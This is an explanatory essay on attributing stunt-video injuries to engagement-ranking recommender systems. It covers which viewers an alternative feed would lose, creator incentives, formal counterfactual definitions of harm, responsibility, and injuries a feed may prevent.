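### Which viewers the alternative would lose

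The calculation assumes that the 60 million people who no longer see the video are as likely to copy it as the 40 million who still do. That is doubtful, because a recommender that predicts interest well will show a stunt first to the people most drawn to stunts. Suppose 10 million of the 100 million viewers are thrill-seekers and make 800 of the 1,000 attempts. In each row below, the alternative reaches 40 million people.

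| Who still sees the video | Injuries under the alternative | Injuries attributable to the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million thrill-seekers, 31 million others | 16 | 4 |
| 4 million thrill-seekers, 36 million others | 8 | 12 |
| 2 million thrill-seekers, 38 million others | 5 | 15 |

A chronological feed might resemble the top row, since thrill-seekers tend to follow accounts that post stunts. A feed of random posts, like Kalra's, would be closer to the bottom row. An investigator who knows only the total number of views can't tell these cases apart, even though the objective's share ranges from about a fifth to three-quarters.

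Some of the lost viewers would still find the video without the recommender. If a third of the 60 million searched for it, or got it from a friend or another app, the 12 injuries assigned to the objective would fall to 8. People who go looking for a stunt are probably more eager to try it. If that third made half of the lost viewers' attempts, the number assigned would be 6.

Other platforms complicate the calculation further. The users whom Kalra's random feed affected most spent more time on other apps, and the videos of car thefts were on Instagram as well as TikTok. Suppose two apps show the stunt to the same 100 million people, and if only one app changed its objective, all of them would still see the stunt on the other. Each company could truthfully say that its own objective accounts for none of the injuries, even if changing both objectives would prevent 12.

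### What creators film

A new ranking would eventually change which videos creators make, because they notice what gets an audience. Re-running X's published code on old posts can't capture this, and neither can showing users a reordered feed, because both change only the order of what has already been made.

There is good evidence that attention makes people post more. Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, followed 9,000 TikTok creators who made 750,000 videos. In the month after a video went viral, its creator posted 190% more a day than would otherwise be expected, or nearly three times as much. Srinivasan found evidence against the explanation that these creators were already getting better at making videos. Creators who did and didn't go viral showed similar trends beforehand, and the increase faded, which improving skill wouldn't explain. On TikTok, the hope of money or fame could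 account for some of the increase.

Srinivasan also ran an experiment on Reddit, using bots to add comments to randomly chosen people's posts. Three extra comments led people to post 15% more over the following week. Six extra comments had no effect on average, partly because other users disliked the comments or suspected bots.

On Reddit, the first 20 upvotes (the site's version of likes) encouraged posting much more than the next 200 did. If stunt creators respond in the same way, cutting a video's audience from 100 million to 40 million would barely discourage its creator. A ranking that left most stunts with almost no audience could discourage creators much more.

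Users also vary widely in how they respond to engagement. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyses an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users, in which the company gave some people's posts higher ranking scores for two weeks. Each extra like, reply or retweet led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the next two weeks, but led the most responsive 1% to each spend more than two extra minutes. Users also posted more. If attention drives people to film dangerous acts, it may mainly drive a small, highly responsive group like this.

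Mummalaneni and colleagues warn that the experiment can't show what would happen if Twitter boosted everyone, because equal boosts would leave the order of posts unchanged. A test that demoted a few stunt creators would have a similar weakness, because rivals' stunts would take their places and viewers might see as many stunts as before.

Both studies count posts but don't measure how dangerous they are. The closest evidence on what creators choose to make comes from a programme TikTok began in 2023, which paid eligible creators for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compared random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after the programme began, and found that the number of long videos rose from 39 to 103. The share of conspiracy videos stayed stable. The study had no control group, but the result suggests that creators make more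 of the specific thing a platform rewards. Whether rewarding replies and viewing time leads to more danger depends on whether dangerous posts are an easy way to get them.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) presents an economic model in which creators compete for engagement by improving their work and by using tricks such as clickbait. Ranking for engagement rewards both, and can leave users worse off than random recommendations would. Once creators adapt, it can even produce less engagement than ranking for quality. The model doesn't include injuries, but a dangerous act that draws attention to a dull video would work like one of these tricks, so ranking for engagement could reward it too.

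A safety threshold might not solve the problem. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that shows only content above a minimum quality. In the model, able creators make just enough effort to pass, and others give up. Creators facing a limit on visible danger might likewise film stunts that fall just within it.

Creators would also have to know about the limit. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) describes a survey that asked creators whether they thought their handling of rude comments affected how widely recommenders promoted their work. Creators usually have to guess what affects promotion, so what people film might not change for months after a company changes its weights.

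The chain also leaves out people who get hurt while filming for an audience without copying anyone. Suppose creators film 500 such stunts and one in 50 causes an injury, which adds 10 injuries to the original 20. If they would have filmed only 300 under the alternative, the objective accounts for 4 of the 10, and its total rises from 12 of 20 to 16 of 30.

### Two apps and one broken arm

Even with perfect data, an investigator would have to decide what it means for a ranking to harm someone. Computer scientists have proposed exact definitions of harm, mainly with medical software and self-driving cars in mind.

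Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the idea that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. The analyst chooses a default action for comparison and gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person. The harm is the expected loss compared with the default:

harm = Σ P(the default would have led to outcome y\*, given what happened) × max(0, utility of y\* − utility of the actual outcome)

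The sum covers every outcome y\* that the default might have led to, and the max leaves out those no better than the actual outcome. If being unhurt has a utility of 1 and being hurt has a utility of 0, the harm to an injured person equals the probability of causation.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, begin with causes. On their definition, an action, rather than some alternative, caused one outcome rather than another if it meets three conditions:

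- The action and the outcome both happened.
- Switching to the alternative would have produced the other outcome, if some set of other facts (possibly none) stayed as they actually were.
- No smaller part of the action would meet the first two conditions.

The action harmed the person if it caused a worse outcome than some alternative would have produced in this way, and if the utility of the actual outcome was also below a default, the level the analyst treats as normal for that person. Strict harm also requires that, with nothing held fixed, the person would have done no worse under the alternative than they actually did.

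Suppose a boy breaks his arm after watching the same stunt video on two companies' apps, either of which would have been enough to make him try it. If the default is that one app doesn't show him the video, Richens and colleagues' definition assigns no harm to that app, and the but-for test gives the same result. The definition gives a harm of 1 only if the default is that neither app shows the video, so it attributes the broken arm to the two companies together but to neither alone.

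Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, analyses a case with the same structure, in which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to burn down a forest. Lightning and the match together are a cause of the fire, and each is only "part of a cause". Under this definition, the two apps together harmed the boy.

The verdict changes if the model also includes how the fire started, with separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both". The first two are false. If they stay false when the lightning is removed, "both" becomes false too, and there is no fire. The lightning is therefore a cause by itself, and so is the match. Under this richer model, each app harmed the boy. Halpern considers this a strength, since anyone who includes those variables presumably cares about the mechanism, but it also means that whoever draws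 up the model can decide the verdict.

The definitions agree more easily if the boy sees the video on the first app and gets hurt before he opens the second. Beckers and colleagues' definition holds fixed the fact that the second app never prompted him. Given that fact, he would have been fine without the first app, so the first app harmed him and the second didn't. Richens and colleagues' basic formula gives zero harm because, without the first app, the second would have shown him the video later. They therefore offer a version that ignores chosen side effects of an action, such as making the second app's recommendation irrelevant. Under that version, the first app did harm him.

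These verdicts are about showing the video. Judging the engagement objective requires a comparison with another ranking, and if that ranking would also have put the video in the boy's feed, there is no harm under either definition.

### The same facts, different totals

The choice of default action can decide a case regardless of the evidence. If the default is whatever the industry normally does, and the industry ranks for engagement, then a company that does the same harms nobody by definition. Beckers and colleagues make this objection with the example of a doctor who follows standard guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the sensible default in that example is no treatment, because the question is what the drug did. Their reply works only because they chose the default to suit the question.

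The definitions can also give different totals even when everyone agrees on the facts. Richens and colleagues describe two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

| | Patients harmed by the first treatment | Patients harmed by the second treatment |
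|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues count patients as harmed if they died after treatment and would have lived without it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, also compare the treatments with each other. They count 16% of patients as harmed by the first treatment because those patients died after receiving it and would have survived with the second.

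The stunt video has the same problem. Suppose that 5 of the 8 children who would have been hurt anyway would have got the video from a friend if the feed hadn't shown it to them. The chain calculation excludes these 5 and attributes 12 injuries to the objective. Beckers and colleagues' definition includes them, for a total of 17, because the feed showed them the video first and the friend never sent it.

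Richens and colleagues think this way of holding facts fixed counts too many cases as harm. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy shoots the soldier because no rescue is under way. If the officer had tried, a second enemy would have shot the soldier instead. The officer could not have saved him, yet counts as having harmed him if we hold fixed the fact that the second enemy did not shoot.

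*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of causation, reports that researchers have no universally accepted definition of what it means for one event to have caused another, and that some would rather keep several definitions.

For feeds, keeping several seems sensible. A regulator choosing between rankings needs to know how many injuries each would cause, which is the 12. A court considering the case of one of the five children has reason to care that the feed is what actually reached her.

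### Who is responsible

One side of the public debate holds that a company is responsible because it runs an optimizer that doesn't account for injury, at a scale where injuries are predictable. With 20 injuries expected, the chance that nobody gets hurt is about two in a billion, so the company can be almost certain that someone will be injured, even though it can't predict which viewer.

Each viewer's risk is one in five million, which most people would treat as zero. Beckers and colleagues discuss giving small probabilities so little weight when adding up harm, because this matches how people react to familiar risks such as driving. It would be a bad rule for a platform, because it would put the harm at zero even though 20 people went to hospital.

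The prediction is much weaker for a single ordinary video. With 100,000 viewers and the same rates, there is a 98% chance that nobody gets hurt. A company can foresee injuries from its whole catalogue without being able to predict which videos will lead to them.

In *Does YouTube's Algorithm Reward Risky Prank Content?*, Moses (2026), who worked on harmful and dangerous content at YouTube, describes creators who pushed limits "in pursuit of social clout" and made many videos that the company had to remove quickly. This supports the claim that people take risks for attention. It also shows that platforms have safeguards beyond the ranking formula, because people like Moses look for dangers that the formula doesn't account for.

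The opposing view is that viewers, creators, manufacturers and friends cause most of the harm. Children played choking games long before TikTok, and Texas A&M University notes that most of the 82 people in the CDC's count of deaths were alone when they died. The Kia thefts were possible because the cars lacked immobilizers. Creators choose what to film, though they don't always accept responsibility for what follows. UNSW (2025) reports that most of the Australian travel influencers in one study saw themselves as entertainers, not educators, even though their posts prompt people to visit places where some have fallen or drowned.

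The objective can still cause injuries when all of this is true. Suppose the manufacturer of the equipment in the invented stunt could make it ten times safer. That change alone would prevent 18 of the 20 injuries, changing the ranking alone would prevent 12, and doing both would prevent about 19. The 18 and the 12 overlap, so the manufacturer can't subtract its 18 from the total to show that the ranking was responsible for only 2. Nor does the manufacturer's failure to make the equipment safer clear the platform of all responsibility.

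The number of injuries an engagement objective causes depends on other causes too, including what people film, what they own and who their friends are. With the safer equipment, the objective would still account for 60% of the injuries, but that would be about one injury instead of 12.

The case against the optimizer also needs more than the fact that it doesn't account for injury, because a chronological feed doesn't either. It depends on whether dangerous videos get more of whatever the ranker rewards, and the audits gave mixed evidence on that. An objective that favours dangerous videos only for the people most drawn to them could still do a lot of harm, but a platform-wide average would hide it.

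Deciding who should pay for the injuries or change their practices is a separate judgment from identifying the causes. It depends on who could have foreseen the injuries and who could have prevented them most cheaply. A platform is a strong candidate because it can change a ranking weight in an afternoon, but so were the carmakers that left out a standard part.

### Injuries that the feed prevents

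The 12 injuries are the difference between two totals, so they don't reveal how many people the objective harmed. If the 8 people hurt under the alternative are all among the 20 hurt under the engagement objective, the objective harmed 12 people and protected nobody. If they are 8 different people, it harmed 20 and protected 8. Richens and colleagues prove the general relationship:

change in expected utility = expected benefit − expected harm

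A trial can estimate the left side, but it can usually only set limits on the two terms on the right, because nobody can observe the same person under both rankings.

An engagement objective might also prevent injuries unrelated to stunts. Kalra's experiment showed that personalised ranking increases the time people spend scrolling, and teenagers might otherwise spend some of that time on riskier activities, such as cycling. The feed might also show someone a first-aid video that they later use to save a life.

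Whether to subtract the injuries a ranking prevents depends on the purpose. A regulator choosing a ranking should count them, because otherwise it could order a change that puts more people in hospital. A court compensating a boy for his broken arm should not, because the boy gains nothing from a stranger having stayed off a bicycle. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point with a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. Counting lives saved against lives lost favours killing him. But if each person's default is their current state of health, killing him harms him, while leaving him alone does not harm the patients.

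There are positions in between. Richens and colleagues let a decision-maker give extra weight to harm, using a number λ:

value = expected utility − λ × expected harm

If λ is 0, a ranking that injures 12 people and protects 18 is better than the default by 6. If λ is 1, each injury the ranking causes counts double, so the ranking is worse than the default by 6. λ can't be derived mathematically, so a regulator would have to choose it openly.

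Any subtraction of benefits from harms also has to measure both against the same alternative ranking. A first-aid video counts in the objective's favour only if the alternative would have shown it to fewer people who needed it. If time spent indoors counts as a benefit, lost sleep and glances at a phone while driving have to count as harms.

Injuries also differ in severity, from a sprained wrist to a death, which makes rankings harder to compare. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm* that asking which of two options leaves more people better off can lead in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment on this test, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Three rankings could form the same circle if their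 injuries varied in severity. Sawant and Stensrud avoid the circle by assigning each outcome a utility and comparing averages, which requires someone to decide how many sprained wrists are as bad as a death.

For now, a net total of injuries would be mostly guesswork. Suppose ten million teenagers have a million hospital-treated injuries a year. A 0.1% change would be 1,000 injuries, far more than most stunts cause. Extra scrolling might prevent that many by keeping teenagers indoors, or add that many by making them tired and distracted. Nobody has measured either effect, and whether a ranking causes more injuries than it prevents depends on both. Until someone measures them, it would be more honest to report the injuries a ranking causes and those it prevents in separate columns, with the second largely blank.
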